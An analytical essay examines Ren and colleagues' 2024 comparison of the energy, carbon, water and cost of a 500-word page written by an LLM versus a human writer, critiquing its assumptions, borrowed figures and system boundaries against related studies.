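# Ren, Tomlinson, Black and Torrance on the environmental impact of large language models compared with human labor

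## The two accounts the paper set out to reconcile

In *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (*Scientific Reports*, November 1, 2024), Shaolei Ren, Bill Tomlinson, Rebecca Black and Andrew Torrance compare the energy use, water use, carbon emissions and cost of having a person or a large language model write the same 500-word page. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text of its own; ChatGPT runs on one. They estimate that an American writer's footprint or cost is 40 to 150 times that of a typical model, depending on the measure. They call this figure the human-to-LLM ratio. It is the human's footprint or cost for a given output divided by the model's, so a value above 1 favors the model.

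The title refers to two bodies of work with opposite conclusions, one treating AI as a "sustainability problem" and the other as a "sustainability solution". The paper's four authors had worked on both sides. Ren, who teaches electrical and computer engineering at the University of California, Riverside, studies AI's water use. He gave a talk on the subject in Vienna in the fall of 2024, which Danelski (2025) describes in *Professor's TED Talk warns of AI's hidden water costs*. Tomlinson and Black, of UC Irvine, and Torrance, a law professor at the University of Kansas, had already published a study in which AI had a far lower environmental impact than people.

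Their joint paper uses life cycle assessment (LCA), a standardized method (ISO 14040 and 14044) for adding up a product's environmental impacts from raw materials to waste. For a cotton T-shirt, that includes growing the cotton, milling it, washing the shirt for years and sending it to landfill. Comparing two products this way requires a functional unit, the output that both must deliver. Paper towels and an electric hand dryer, for instance, should be compared per pair of dried hands. The analyst also has to set a system boundary, which defines what the assessment includes and omits. Whether a home-cooked dinner has less impact than a takeaway may depend on whether the drive to the supermarket is counted. The two accounts of AI disagree mostly about units and boundaries, and much less about physical measurements.

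### AI as a "sustainability problem"

The most famous number in the first account comes from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language). They trained several models of the time for up to a day each, mostly on a single graphics processor (GPU), and multiplied the measured power draw by the training times reported in the models' original papers. They then added 58% for cooling and other data-center overhead and converted the electricity to emissions at 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, their figure for the U.S. average. The results for single models were modest. Training the larger version of the Transformer, the design that today's language models are based on, came to 192 pounds of CO2e (carbon dioxide equivalent, which also covers other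 greenhouse gases), about a tenth of their figure for one passenger's air travel between New York and San Francisco.

The car comparison comes from another line of the same table. Researchers at Google had used neural architecture search, which automatically tries many variants of a model's design, to find a better Transformer, and had reported 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues estimated the search's emissions rather than measuring them. They scaled up from the larger Transformer's published training time, 84 hours on eight GPUs for 300,000 steps, and arrived at 274,120 hours and 626,155 pounds of CO2e. That is about five times the 126,000 pounds an average car emits over its lifetime, fuel included.

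The comparison is uneven even on its own terms, because the car's figure covers manufacture as well as fuel, as MIT Technology Review (2019) pointed out, while the figure for the search covers only electricity. The search figure therefore includes the operational footprint, which comes from running equipment, but leaves out the embodied footprint, which comes from making it.

The emissions from a one-off architecture search came to be misread as those from training a model. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell herself co-wrote, traces the misreading to a widely shared tweet that showed the table, after which the press picked up the number. MIT Technology Review said near the top of its report that training "several common large AI models" can emit 626,000 pounds, and mentioned the architecture search only further down. In April 2025,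 Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use and found that 9% still repeated the comparison to five cars.

The estimate for the search was itself far too high. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), written almost entirely by Google researchers, put the real emissions at 3.2 metric tons, 88 times less than Strubell's 284. Strubell and colleagues had assumed full-size training at every step, but the search had run on a small stand-in task, and Google's chips and data center were more efficient than the average ones in the estimate. Outsiders had no access to Google's records, and the Google team did not blame them for the error. The team was more critical of later papers that mistook the search for ordinary training. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson,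 Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) calculates that training the model the search produced emits 2.4 kilograms, about 120,000 times less than the 284 tons in circulation. The 2021 paper likens the confusion to counting all the emissions from the supercomputer simulations used to design an LED bulb against every bulb made.

Ren and colleagues repeat the misreading, writing that training "just one LLM" can consume as much energy as five cars do over their lifetimes. The original compares carbon emissions, not energy, and it concerns a search that Strubell and colleagues estimated at more than 3,000 full training runs of a translation model. Ren and colleagues also cite the wrong version, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2020), *Energy and Policy Considerations for Modern Deep Learning Research*. This short later paper leaves out the car comparison and halves the estimate to 313,078 pounds, or the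 lifetime emissions of two and a half cars, because Amazon's cloud service had by then reported 50% renewable electricity. The 2024 calculation and its result don't depend on this claim about cars.

The five-car estimate, which was too high for an ordinary model in 2019, is too low for large models today. Luccioni and colleagues cite company reports that training emitted 1,248 metric tons for Google's Gemma family of models and 11,390 for Meta's Llama 3 family. The Llama 3 figure is over 40 times the 2019 estimate.

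Ren's contribution to the first account concerns water. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), on which Ren is corresponding author, distinguishes water withdrawal, the water taken from a source, from water consumption, the part that evaporates or otherwise does not return to the source. A shower withdraws a good deal of water but consumes little, since most of it goes down the drain to a treatment plant and then back to a river. A lawn sprinkler on a hot afternoon consumes much of what it withdraws.

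Li and colleagues estimate the water consumption of a computing task by adding the water that evaporates in cooling the data center to the water that evaporates at the power plants supplying it. They calculate each part by multiplying an amount of electricity by a rate in liters per kilowatt-hour, and both rates vary with place, weather and season. Their full formula also includes the embodied water in chips and servers, but they left this out of their worked example for lack of data.

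Li and colleagues used the example of GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model whose successors first powered ChatGPT. They assumed that inference, which means running a trained model to answer a request, takes 0.004 kilowatt-hours per request, with up to 800 words of input and 150 to 300 words of output. This figure comes from OpenAI's statement that GPT-3 needs on the order of 0.4 kilowatt-hours to generate 100 pages. At average U.S. rates, each request would use 2.2 milliliters of water at the data center and 14.7 at the power plants, or 500 milliliters for about 30 responses. Across Microsoft's data-center locations, the number of responses per 500 milliliters ranged from about 10 in Washington State to 70 in Ireland. Li and colleagues summarized the range as roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses, and thought the true water use could be several times higher.

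This figure is now historical and applies to one old model under one set of assumptions. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, cites Google's much lower figure of 0.26 milliliters for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant. Google counts only on-site water, however, so its figure should be compared with the 2.2 milliliters, not the 16.9, and is about eight times lower. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) still uses the old figure, but applies it to 10 to 50 "AI responses" in general. The same paper gives AI's water footprint in 2027 as 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic meters, which is Li and colleagues' projection for withdrawal. They usually use "water footprint" to mean consumption, which they projected at 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic meters, one-eleventh as much.

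### AI as a "sustainability solution"

The second account is *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024). It began in December 2022, when Tomlinson turned to ChatGPT to get a stalled paper moving. According to UC Irvine, he warned Torrance that he could not make it part of his work if every query was "like flying to France and back". They worked with Black and the computer scientist Donald Patterson (not the David Patterson of the Google papers) to compare the emissions of AI and humans doing the same tasks. A preprint followed in March 2023 and the published version in February 2024.

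For the model, they divide the emissions from training among the queries it serves and add the emissions from answering each one. Training GPT-3 produced 552 metric tons of CO2e. They assume ten million queries a day and a complete retraining every month, which raises the estimate, and get 1.84 grams per query. They then add 0.38 grams for the answer, taken from an informal online estimate, for a total of 2.2 grams per ChatGPT query. The total for BLOOM, an open model of similar size, is 1.6 grams. The introduction to the same article attributes the five-car figure to GPT-3, but GPT-3 did not exist when Strubell and colleagues published, and its 552 tons would equal the emissions of nearly ten cars.

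Tomlinson and colleagues estimate a human writer's emissions by multiplying an average resident's hourly emissions by the time it takes to write a page. They use Mark Twain's reported rate of 300 words an hour, so a 250-word page takes about 50 minutes. An American who emits 15 metric tons a year averages 1.7 kilograms an hour, including hours asleep, which comes to about 1,400 grams for the page. For a resident of India, at 1.9 tons a year, the figure is 180 grams. Critics object to attributing so much of a writer's overall emissions to the writing.

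The headline result is that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less CO2e per page than a human writer. The low end compares ChatGPT with the Indian writer, and the high end compares BLOOM with the American, though the body of the article gives 1,400 for that pair. These ratios are larger than the printed grams imply. If one query writes one page, the American writer's 1,400 grams is about 640 times ChatGPT's 2.2 grams, but the article gives 1,100. For the Indian writer, the ratio is about 80, but the article gives 130. The article's text does not explain the difference. Correcting it would not reverse the result, but I would not rely on the exact bounds.

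The gap is too small to reverse the result, but the exact bounds deserve little weight.

The image figures do follow from their inputs. An average price of $200 and an hourly rate of $62.50 imply 3.2 hours per illustration, hence 5,500 grams of CO2e for an American illustrator and 690 for an Indian one. The paper assigns OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 the same 2.2 grams as a ChatGPT query, on the grounds that both relied on GPT-3. It assigns the competing Midjourney 1.9 grams, based on a loose remark by Midjourney's chief executive about the number of operations an image takes. By these figures, the AI systems emit 310 to 2,900 times less CO2e per image than the illustrators, but the evidence for the AI figures is rather thin.

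An aside in the article considerably shrinks the LLM's advantage. An American who spends a minute typing a prompt and four seconds waiting for the reply has, at the same hourly rate, a footprint of 30 grams, about fifteen times the AI's. Counting that minute lowers the human-to-LLM ratio for a page from the hundreds to a little over 40. The ratio would fall further if the model's draft needed more revision than a person's, but Tomlinson and colleagues don't count editing for either.

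The comparison also depends on what the model replaces. Tomlinson told UC Irvine that AI is not necessarily an environmental blight compared with a human collaborator, but "If you compare it to a word processor, it's a train wreck." That seems right for a single operation such as a spell check, but it is less clear for a whole page. By the study's own estimate, running a laptop for as long as a person takes to write a page emits 27 grams, about twelve times as much as the ChatGPT query.

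This reflects a distinction between two kinds of LCA. In an attributional assessment, the analyst assigns an activity a share of existing impacts; in a consequential one, the analyst estimates how total impacts change depending on whether the activity takes place. On a bus with 40 passengers, each passenger's attributional share is a fortieth of the fuel, but the consequential effect of one passenger staying home is close to zero because the bus runs anyway. Tomlinson and colleagues give the writer an attributional share of a year's emissions, most of which would occur whether or not she wrote the page. According to Luccioni and colleagues, a claim that switching to AI avoids those emissions also needs a counterfactual scenario, a systematic analysis of consequences, and an allowance for rebound effects, in which greater efficiency or lower cost increases use and cancels some or all of the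 saving.

Ren's paper with Tomlinson, Black and Torrance kept the earlier study's method of assigning a writer a share of her yearly footprint, along with Twain's writing speed of 300 words an hour. Its water accounting came from Ren's earlier work, including the U.S. average rates behind the half-liter bottle estimate.

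## How the paper calculates the footprint of one page

Ren and colleagues calculate the footprint of writing a 500-word page for both a language model and a person. Their "typical" model is Llama-3-70B, which Meta lets anyone download. It has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

### The model's page

The calculation starts with the electricity that the GPUs draw. Ren and colleagues take 0.008 kilowatt-hours for a reply of more than 350 tokens to a medium-length prompt. A token is a word or part of a word, and by their count a 500-word page needs about 667. They raise the figure to 0.010 kilowatt-hours to allow for the longer text. A server also contains processors, memory and other parts, which they assume take 40% of its electricity, so the GPUs' share is 60%:

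0.010 kWh ÷ 0.6 = 0.0167 kWh for the server

The building around the server needs electricity too, mostly for cooling. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment, so a PUE of 1 would mean no overhead at all. Ren and colleagues use 1.17, citing Microsoft's 2022 blog post on the efficiency of its data centers:

0.0167 kWh × 1.17 = 0.0195 kWh for the page

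The electricity used to produce one page would run a 10-watt LED bulb for about two hours. To get emissions, Ren and colleagues multiply this electricity use by the carbon intensity of U.S. electricity, which was 0.39 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2022. The result is 7.6 grams of carbon dioxide per page.

The water estimate follows the method of Li and colleagues. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of liters a data center uses on site per kilowatt-hour of computing, so the paper's value of 0.55 applies to the server's electricity. The power plants have to supply the whole building, so their 3.14 liters per kilowatt-hour apply to the larger figure:

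0.0167 kWh × 0.55 L/kWh = 9 ml at the data center

0.0195 kWh × 3.14 L/kWh = 61 ml at the power plants

Ren and colleagues give the total as 70.5 milliliters. Finally, they double the carbon and water, but not the energy, to cover the manufacture of the hardware. This brings the page's carbon to 15 grams and its water to 140 milliliters.

### The writer's page

Ren and colleagues assume a writing speed of 300 words an hour, Mark Twain's rate, so a 500-word page takes 1.67 hours. Like Tomlinson and colleagues, they calculate the page's footprint by dividing an average person's annual footprint by the 8,760 hours in a year and multiplying by 1.67. They justify this by arguing that an employer pays for part of the writer's life.

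For energy they count only electricity used at home, which averaged 4,437 kilowatt-hours per American in 2020:

4,437 kWh ÷ 8,760 × 1.67 = 0.85 kWh

For carbon they use emissions from electricity generation, 4.20 metric tons per American in 2023:

4,200 kg ÷ 8,760 × 1.67 = 0.80 kg, or 800 grams

The water calculation starts with the roughly 310 liters an American withdraws at home each day. Ren and colleagues assume that urban households consume 10% of what they withdraw and rural households 30%. With 80% of the population in urban areas, the average is 14%, or 43.4 liters a day, and the writer consumes 3.0 of those liters while writing the page. Generating the writer's 0.85 kilowatt-hours of electricity consumes another 2.7 liters, for a total of 5.7 liters.

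Ren and colleagues could have chosen larger figures for the human. Counting all the energy an American uses, including fuel for transport and industry, would raise the energy ratio from 44 to about 860, and counting all carbon emissions would raise the carbon ratio from 53 to about 177. The 860 isn't a like-for-like comparison, though, because it divides the energy in fuels by the model's electricity, and power plants lose much of a fuel's energy as heat.

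Llama-3-70B is free to download, so Ren and colleagues estimate the cost using GPT-4-32k, OpenAI's most expensive option in May 2024, at $120 per million output tokens. A page of 667 tokens costs $0.08, not counting the prompt. At the U.S. federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, without benefits, a page by a human writer costs $12.08, about 150 times as much.

### A smaller model and an Indian writer

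Ren and colleagues also tested Gemma-2B-it, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters that can run on a phone. They ran it on 5,000 prompts using a single Nvidia A100 GPU and found that a 500-word response took about 0.0002 kilowatt-hours, including electricity for the processor and memory. They did not optimize batching, in which a GPU works on several requests at once. With the same data-center overhead, grid and doubling as before, a page comes to 0.00024 kilowatt-hours, 0.18 grams of carbon dioxide and 1.7 milliliters of water.

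The measurement has only one significant digit, so 0.0002 could represent anything from 0.00015 to 0.00025. Over that range, the U.S. energy ratio runs from about 2,900 to 4,800. Ren and colleagues also do not compare the quality of the pages. By using 500 words as the functional unit, they treat a page from a model small enough for a phone as equal to one from Llama-3-70B or from a person, which is a generous assumption for many kinds of writing.

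For an Indian writer, Ren and colleagues keep the same writing speed but use India's national averages. India uses 1,395 kilowatt-hours of electricity per person a year. Homes account for a quarter of that, or 349 kilowatt-hours, which works out to 0.066 kilowatt-hours for the page. Electricity generation emits about 1 metric ton per person a year, or 190 grams for the page. Home water use of about 15 liters a day, plus the water used to generate electricity, comes to 1.3 liters for the page. At a minimum wage of $6 for an eight-hour day, the page costs $1.25.

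The human-to-LLM ratios are as follows:

| Measure | Llama-3-70B, U.S. writer | Llama-3-70B, Indian writer | Gemma-2B-it, U.S. writer | Gemma-2B-it, Indian writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 44 | 3.4 | 3,500 | 280 |
| Carbon | 53 | 13 | 4,400 | 1,100 |
| Water | 40 | 9.1 | 3,300 | 760 |
| Cost | 150 | 16 | 1,200 | 130 |

In the table's cost row, the Llama columns use the price of GPT-4-32k, and the Gemma columns use the price of GPT-4o, $15 per million output tokens.

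The upper end of the headline range of 40 to 150 is the cost ratio. The three environmental ratios for an American writer and Llama-3-70B lie between 40 and 53. In the Gemma columns, the cost ratio is the low end instead. The abstract gives 1,200 to 4,400 for the American writer, but the environmental ratios alone start at 3,300.

### The borrowed energy figure

The paper calculates the model's carbon and water footprints as multiples of its electricity use, so an error in the initial 0.008 kilowatt-hours would shift all three environmental ratios for Llama-3-70B together. That figure comes from *DynamoLLM* (Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of ways to save energy when running language models. The researchers tested several open models on a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, varying the request length, the number of GPUs sharing a model and the GPU clock speed.

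They report no figure of 8 watt-hours (0.008 kilowatt-hours) for Llama-3-70B. Their range for medium prompts with long replies is 4.5 to 7.1 watt-hours, but that is for the older Llama2-70B. For Llama-3-70B they report only medium-length replies, at 4.3 to 6.5 watt-hours. On those medium requests, with all eight GPUs at the highest clock speed, the newer model used 19% more energy than the older one. Adding 19% to 7.1 gives 8.4, so Ren and colleagues may have extrapolated this way.

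Ren and colleagues' increase from 8 to 10 watt-hours is also a guess. Stojkovic and colleagues call a reply long if it has at least 350 tokens. If the replies they tested were close to that minimum, a page of 667 tokens would need nearly twice the energy rather than 25% more. The energy ratio for an American writer would then fall from 44 to about 28.

A larger problem has the opposite effect. Ren and colleagues treat the borrowed figure as the energy for one request, but a server works on many requests at once, and the figure looks far too high to be one request's share. Stojkovic and colleagues obtained it with the server handling 2,000 tokens per second. Eight H100s are rated at a total of 5,600 watts, or 2.8 joules per token at that speed. A 667-token page and a 1,024-token prompt, the longest that counts as medium, would then take about 4,700 joules, or 1.3 watt-hours.

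Two other results suggest the same thing. Energy per request should fall when more requests share the same GPUs, but Stojkovic and colleagues report that it rises from 4.6 watt-hours at low load to 6.6 at high load for medium requests to Llama2-70B, run on eight GPUs at the highest clock speed. Gemma's electricity use also looks implausibly low compared with Llama's. Gemma has about one thirty-fifth of the parameters but, on these figures, uses about one eightieth of the server electricity, even though it ran on an older GPU without optimal batching.

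The most likely explanation is that the figures in *DynamoLLM* include all the energy the GPUs used while a request was running, including energy used for other users' requests. The tables label the figures only as energy consumption. If 1.3 watt-hours is more accurate, all three environmental ratios comparing an American writer with Llama-3-70B rise above 300.

The other steps from GPU to page affect the result much less. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that GPUs account for about two-thirds of the power GPU servers draw. Using that share instead of 60% would lower the model's estimated electricity use by a tenth, although the data come from a cluster used to develop models, not to serve the public. Microsoft reports a PUE of 1.16 and a WUE of 0.34 for its data centers in the Americas for the year to June 2025. Those values would cut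 the estimated water use for a page by only about 6%, because most of that water evaporates at power plants.

Estimates of power-plant water vary more. The paper's 3.14 liters per kilowatt-hour comes from the World Resources Institute's *Guidance for Calculating Water Use Embedded in Purchased Electricity*. Argonne National Laboratory (2016) estimated 0.58 gallons, or 2.2 liters, for the U.S. generation mix of 2015, while Li and colleagues cite a more recent government-laboratory estimate of 4.35 liters. The number is hard to estimate partly because of hydropower, which supplies 6% of the electricity in Argonne's estimate but accounts for nearly half of the water. The choice of estimate has a limited effect on the water ratio because the same factor applies to the writer's electricity. For an American writer, the ratio would be about 47 with Argonne's value and 36 with the highest one.

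### Which side the choices favor

Ren and colleagues measured only one of their inputs, Gemma's electricity use. They took the national averages, grid factors, wages and prices from published sources, mostly official statistics, and these are unlikely to be far off. They assumed the writing speed, the allowance for a longer reply, the 40% for other server parts and the doubling for manufacture, so those figures are less certain.

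Ren and colleagues describe their choices as conservative, meaning that the choices lower the human-to-LLM ratio. That is often true, but the table doesn't count the same electricity use in every row. Human energy includes only electricity used at home, while human carbon includes each person's share of emissions from the whole power sector, which also supplies offices, shops and factories. If both rows counted only home electricity, the American writer's 0.85 kilowatt-hours would emit about 330 grams instead of 800, and the carbon ratio would fall from 53 to about 22. For the Indian writer, it would fall from 13 to about 3.

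Counting the whole power sector in both rows would be equally consistent. It would leave the carbon ratios unchanged and raise the energy ratios to roughly 105 for the American and 14 for the Indian. Either boundary is defensible, but the table uses different ones for energy and carbon, so the differences between those rows are weak evidence about the technology.

The Indian comparison is also mismatched because the writer uses India's grid while the model runs in a U.S. data center. Indian electricity emits 0.716 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, nearly twice the U.S. average. Li and colleagues list a projected PUE of 1.43 for data centers that Microsoft was building in India. Generating a page there with Llama-3-70B would emit 34 grams of carbon dioxide, and the carbon ratio would fall from 13 to 5.6. If the human side included only home electricity, the ratio would be 1.4.

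Doubling the operational emissions to account for manufacture favors the human in the comparison. Ren and colleagues cite estimates that embodied emissions make up around 10 to 30% of a server's total. Even at 30%, the total would be 1.43 times the operational emissions, about 4.3 grams per page less than the doubled figure. They suggest that this kind of margin can cover the emissions from training, which they otherwise leave out because nobody outside the companies knows how many requests a model will serve.

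Whether the margin is enough to offset training depends on that unknown number. At 4.3 grams a page, it would offset the 11,390 metric tons reported for training the Llama 3 family after about 2.6 billion pages. That many pages is plausible for a widely used family of models but not for an obscure one. Ren and colleagues leave out the writer's education, the human counterpart to training.

Doubling the footprint to account for manufacture is less well supported for water, because the studies behind it concern carbon. Li and colleagues mention that Apple attributes 99% of its water footprint to its supply chain. Apple's business is too different for that share to apply here, but it suggests that a factor of two could be far too low. The energy row leaves out manufacture, which favors the model. Doubling the model's energy use as well would halve the energy ratios, to 22 for the American writer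 and 1.7 for the Indian.

Ren and colleagues leave out the writer's computer, partly to avoid double counting, since household electricity already includes some computer use. This substantially lowers the human footprint. A laptop drawing 75 watts, the figure Tomlinson and colleagues use, needs 0.125 kilowatt-hours over 1.67 hours, which is more than six times the electricity for the model's page and nearly twice the Indian writer's entire share of home electricity. Adding it would raise the Indian energy ratio from 3.4 to almost 10. The calculation also leaves out the time a person spends writing the prompt and checking the result, which favors the model.

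Every ratio in the table, including cost, also depends on Twain's writing speed. Someone who writes twice as fast has half the footprint per page. To match the paper's estimate of Llama-3-70B's energy use, an American would have to write about 13,000 words an hour, which is impossible, but an Indian writer would need only about 1,000, or 17 words a minute.

A larger model can also close the gap. Ren and colleagues warn that larger models may use more energy than human labor, especially in India. They mention Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which has almost six times as many parameters as Llama-3-70B. If its energy use grew in proportion, the energy ratio would fall to about 7.5 for the American writer and 0.6 for the Indian writer, who would then use less energy than the model.

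## What should be counted for the human writer

Ren and colleagues assign the American writer 0.85 kilowatt-hours for 1.67 hours of work, an average of about 500 watts. This is the average American's yearly home electricity use, prorated to those hours. It includes air conditioning, hot water, laundry and everything else, and very little of it has to do with writing. Whether to count this electricity toward a page of text affects the result more than any of the figures for the model.

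### The wage argument

Ren and colleagues concede that their method "may seem unconventional" and defend it by analogy with pay. They argue that an employer is "effectively renting a portion of that person's life", typically 40 hours a week, so all of the person's environmental impacts in those hours should be attributed to the labor. They say environmental accounts should follow the same principle as salaries, which support a person's life rather than covering only the calories burned while typing. Otherwise, companies can leave the environmental impact of their workforce out of their accounts.

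This argument has some merit, because a page needs a writer who has eaten and slept, and an account that includes only her laptop leaves out her own footprint. But the calculation doesn't follow the analogy with wages very closely. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, and her pay for those hours has to support her for all 8,760. If environmental accounts worked the same way, they would divide the whole year's footprint among the 2,000 paid hours, and a page would account for 3.7 kilowatt-hours instead of 0.85. Ren and colleagues spread the footprint over every hour of the year, so they assign most of it to her sleep and free time. Their cost figure does follow wages, because it includes the full hourly rate for the time she spends on the page.

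They also allow for a narrower reading, in which the salary supports the employee's life "during work hours at least". The employer would then be responsible for the office's lighting and heating, the computer and perhaps the commute. The calculation omits all of these and instead counts the electricity of a home that may be empty at the time. Emissions from commuting, which the defense mentions, could exceed all the emissions the calculation includes. A writer who drives 20 miles a day in a car that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide a mile emits 8 kilograms. Spread over an eight-hour day, that is about 1,700 grams per page, twice the 800 grams that Ren and colleagues count.

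Part of the price of the model's page goes to wages for engineers, data-center staff and others. By the wage argument, the model's page should include a share of the impact of their lives too. Tomlinson and colleagues, whose method the later paper adopted, left out the people who worked on the AI and compared this to leaving out the writer's parents. The comparison is weak, since nobody pays the parents for the page. Still, the omission probably makes little difference. If the whole $0.08 went to people on the U.S. minimum wage, it would buy 40 seconds of work, and the energy ratio would fall from 44 to about 34. Ren and colleagues point out that OpenAI may be subsidizing its prices heavily, so the true labor share could be larger than this price-based estimate.

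A more serious difficulty is double counting. Household footprints already include the writer's home electricity. If the footprint of the pages she writes for her employer includes it too, the footprints of all households and all products add up to more than total emissions. The method can still compare two ways of producing a page, but its results need adjusting before they can be included in a wider account of emissions.

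### Luccioni's and Pauliuk's objections

The best-known objections predate the 2024 paper and concern the study by Tomlinson and colleagues. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, posted a chart from the preprint and wrote that generative AI emits "3 to 4 orders of magnitude" less carbon dioxide than a person doing the same work. That overstated the study's ratios of 130 to 2,900, which are between 2 and 3.5 orders of magnitude.

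Sasha Luccioni, then climate lead at the AI company Hugging Face and later the first author of *Misinformation by Omission*, objected in an interview with VentureBeat that one can't take a person's carbon footprint "for their whole life and then attribute that to their profession", and that "you can't compare humans to objects". Tomlinson agreed that the analysis needed boundaries and said the version then under review engaged more with life cycle assessment.

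The wage argument directly answers the first of Luccioni's objections, but it is only as good as the analogy it relies on. Her other objection seems easier to answer, because a life cycle assessment can compare two ways of producing a page without treating the producers as alike. But it does point to a real difference. Ren and colleagues liken their method to spreading the footprint of making a server over its working life. A company buys servers to answer requests and would buy fewer if it had fewer requests, whereas a writer would have a home even if she never wrote a page.

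Luccioni also complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew how large its model was, where it ran or how much energy it used. The 2024 paper avoids much of this problem by using an open model, although the energy figure it borrows for that model also has problems.

The industrial ecologist Stefan Pauliuk criticized the study in more detail in 2024, in *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression about the state-of-the-art*, a post for the International Society for Industrial Ecology (IS4IE). He also expected AI to do much better per unit of output, since it is a machine optimized for producing text, but he objected to the quality of the science. He thought the largest flaw was scaling a person's annual footprint down to the time it takes to write a page, because that footprint includes holiday travel, home heating and cooling, and public services, which are not part of writing the page.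 He would accept the method for food, but for buildings he would count only the office space the writer uses.

Ren and colleagues count only the human writer's electricity use, which removes holiday flights and most driving. But their count still includes home cooling and electric heating, which Pauliuk would exclude, and omits food and office space, which he would include. The resulting footprint is smaller than in the earlier study, but the boundary is no closer to the one he proposed.

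Ren and colleagues do better on the model's side. Pauliuk had criticized the earlier study for incomplete coverage of memory, network switches, cooling and buildings, and the 2024 calculation covers most of these, though only with rough multipliers. He also asked for a list of the parts of the economy that each side includes, so that the two could be compared. Ren and colleagues say that their system boundaries include energy, water, carbon and cost, but these are the quantities they measure, not parts of the economy. Without the list, a reader has to work out from the arithmetic that the writer's side includes a refrigerator but not a desk.

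### Shares and savings

Another objection is that the writer emits much the same whether or not she writes. Tomlinson and colleagues come close to raising it when they note that the freed time "may also incur new unexpected environmental costs". The wage argument can't answer this objection, because that argument is about who is responsible for existing impacts. The objection is about how much those impacts would change, which is a consequential question, while the human-to-LLM ratio is attributional.

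Suppose the model replaces all 100 minutes of the writer's work. Her refrigerator and water heater keep running, and the main thing that can change right away is her computer. If it draws 50 watts and she turns it off for those 100 minutes, she saves 0.083 kilowatt-hours while the model uses 0.0195. The net saving is about 0.06 kilowatt-hours, whereas subtracting the model's share of electricity from hers suggests 0.83. If she spends the time writing something else, the computer stays on and total electricity use rises by 0.0195 kilowatt-hours.

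Larger savings are possible over a longer period. A publisher with fewer writers might give up an office, and the writers would no longer drive to it. A writer who loses her income may also consume less, which would reduce her footprint as the wage argument implies, though few people would call that an environmental benefit. But her former employer would have an extra $12 per page to spend on something else, and that spending would have its own footprint.

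*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) asks analysts to verify environmental claims against absolute outcomes and a stated counterfactual (what would otherwise have happened). Ren and colleagues don't state a counterfactual. They call a straightforward replacement of people improbable and accept that the net environmental impact could rise or fall. Yet they write that the model's environmental advantage "creates a strong ethical argument" for widespread adoption. Supporting that conclusion requires an estimate of how total impacts would change, which they don't provide.

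### The opposite result for programmers

In May 2025, researchers at King's College London compared programming by hand with programming assisted by GPT-4 on 12 tasks from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. They found that the assisted work had 32.72 times the carbon footprint, a human-to-LLM ratio of about 0.03. They queried the model repeatedly and estimated that each query used 0.011 kilowatt-hours, including 0.0088 for a share of the training energy. For the human, they counted only a laptop drawing about 4 watts.

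The King's College researchers' energy figure for the model is little more than half of what Ren and colleagues assign to a page, even though it includes training, which Ren and colleagues leave out. The studies differ mainly in the power they assign to the human. Ren and colleagues use 500 watts, about 125 times the 4 watts that the King's College researchers use. If the King's College researchers had assigned 500 watts to the programmer, their result would have favored the model by nearly four to one, ignoring the time a person spends on prompts.

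The 4-watt figure for the laptop is the weakest part of the study. At that rate, a single query uses as much energy as two and three-quarter hours of laptop use, so the model could hardly have come out ahead on a short task. Tomlinson and colleagues assume 75 watts, which is probably too high for a modern laptop. Using their figure would cut the model's disadvantage from a factor of about 33 to less than 2.

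Training is the other large item, at 80% of the energy per query. That amount depends on how many queries the analyst expects the model to serve. The comparison doesn't count the programmer's education. Without training, the model's disadvantage falls to a factor of about 6.5, and with a 75-watt laptop for the programmer as well, the model comes out ahead by almost three to one. These figures are rough because they treat queries as the whole footprint of the assisted work.

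Twelve contest problems are also a small sample, and they only partly resemble ordinary software work. The result is dated, too, because it comes from GPT-4. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's account of the International Collegiate Programming Contest in September 2025, where its system solved all 12 problems, 11 of them with its first answer. The best human team solved 11. A current model should need far fewer repeat queries on tasks like those from Codeforces, but it may also work much longer on each one, so the old result can't simply be scaled down.

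### One page, four boundaries

The table below shows how the comparison changes with what is counted for the human writer. Everything else is fixed, with the model using 0.0195 kilowatt-hours for a page and the writer taking 1.67 hours.

| What counts for the human | Average power | Energy per page | Human-to-LLM ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year's home electricity, spread over 2,000 working hours | 2,200 W | 3.7 kWh | 190 |
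| A year's home electricity, spread over all 8,760 hours (Ren and colleagues) | 510 W | 0.85 kWh | 44 |
| A 50-watt computer | 50 W | 0.083 kWh | 4.3 |
| A 4-watt laptop | 4 W | 0.0067 kWh | 0.34 |

The ratio changes by a factor of more than 500 depending on what is counted for the writer, even though the model and the page stay the same. The break-even point is about 12 watts, roughly the power of one LED bulb, and any boundary that assigns the writer more than that favors the model. The model's advantage is therefore fairly robust for an American or anyone else who writes at this speed on an ordinary computer, but its size depends heavily on the boundary.

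Even the last row depends on the high energy figure that Ren and colleagues took from *DynamoLLM*. If the GPUs need only 1.3 watt-hours per page, as the server's speed suggests, the whole page takes about 2.5 watt-hours. The break-even point then drops to 1.5 watts, and the 4-watt laptop uses 2.6 times as much energy as the model.

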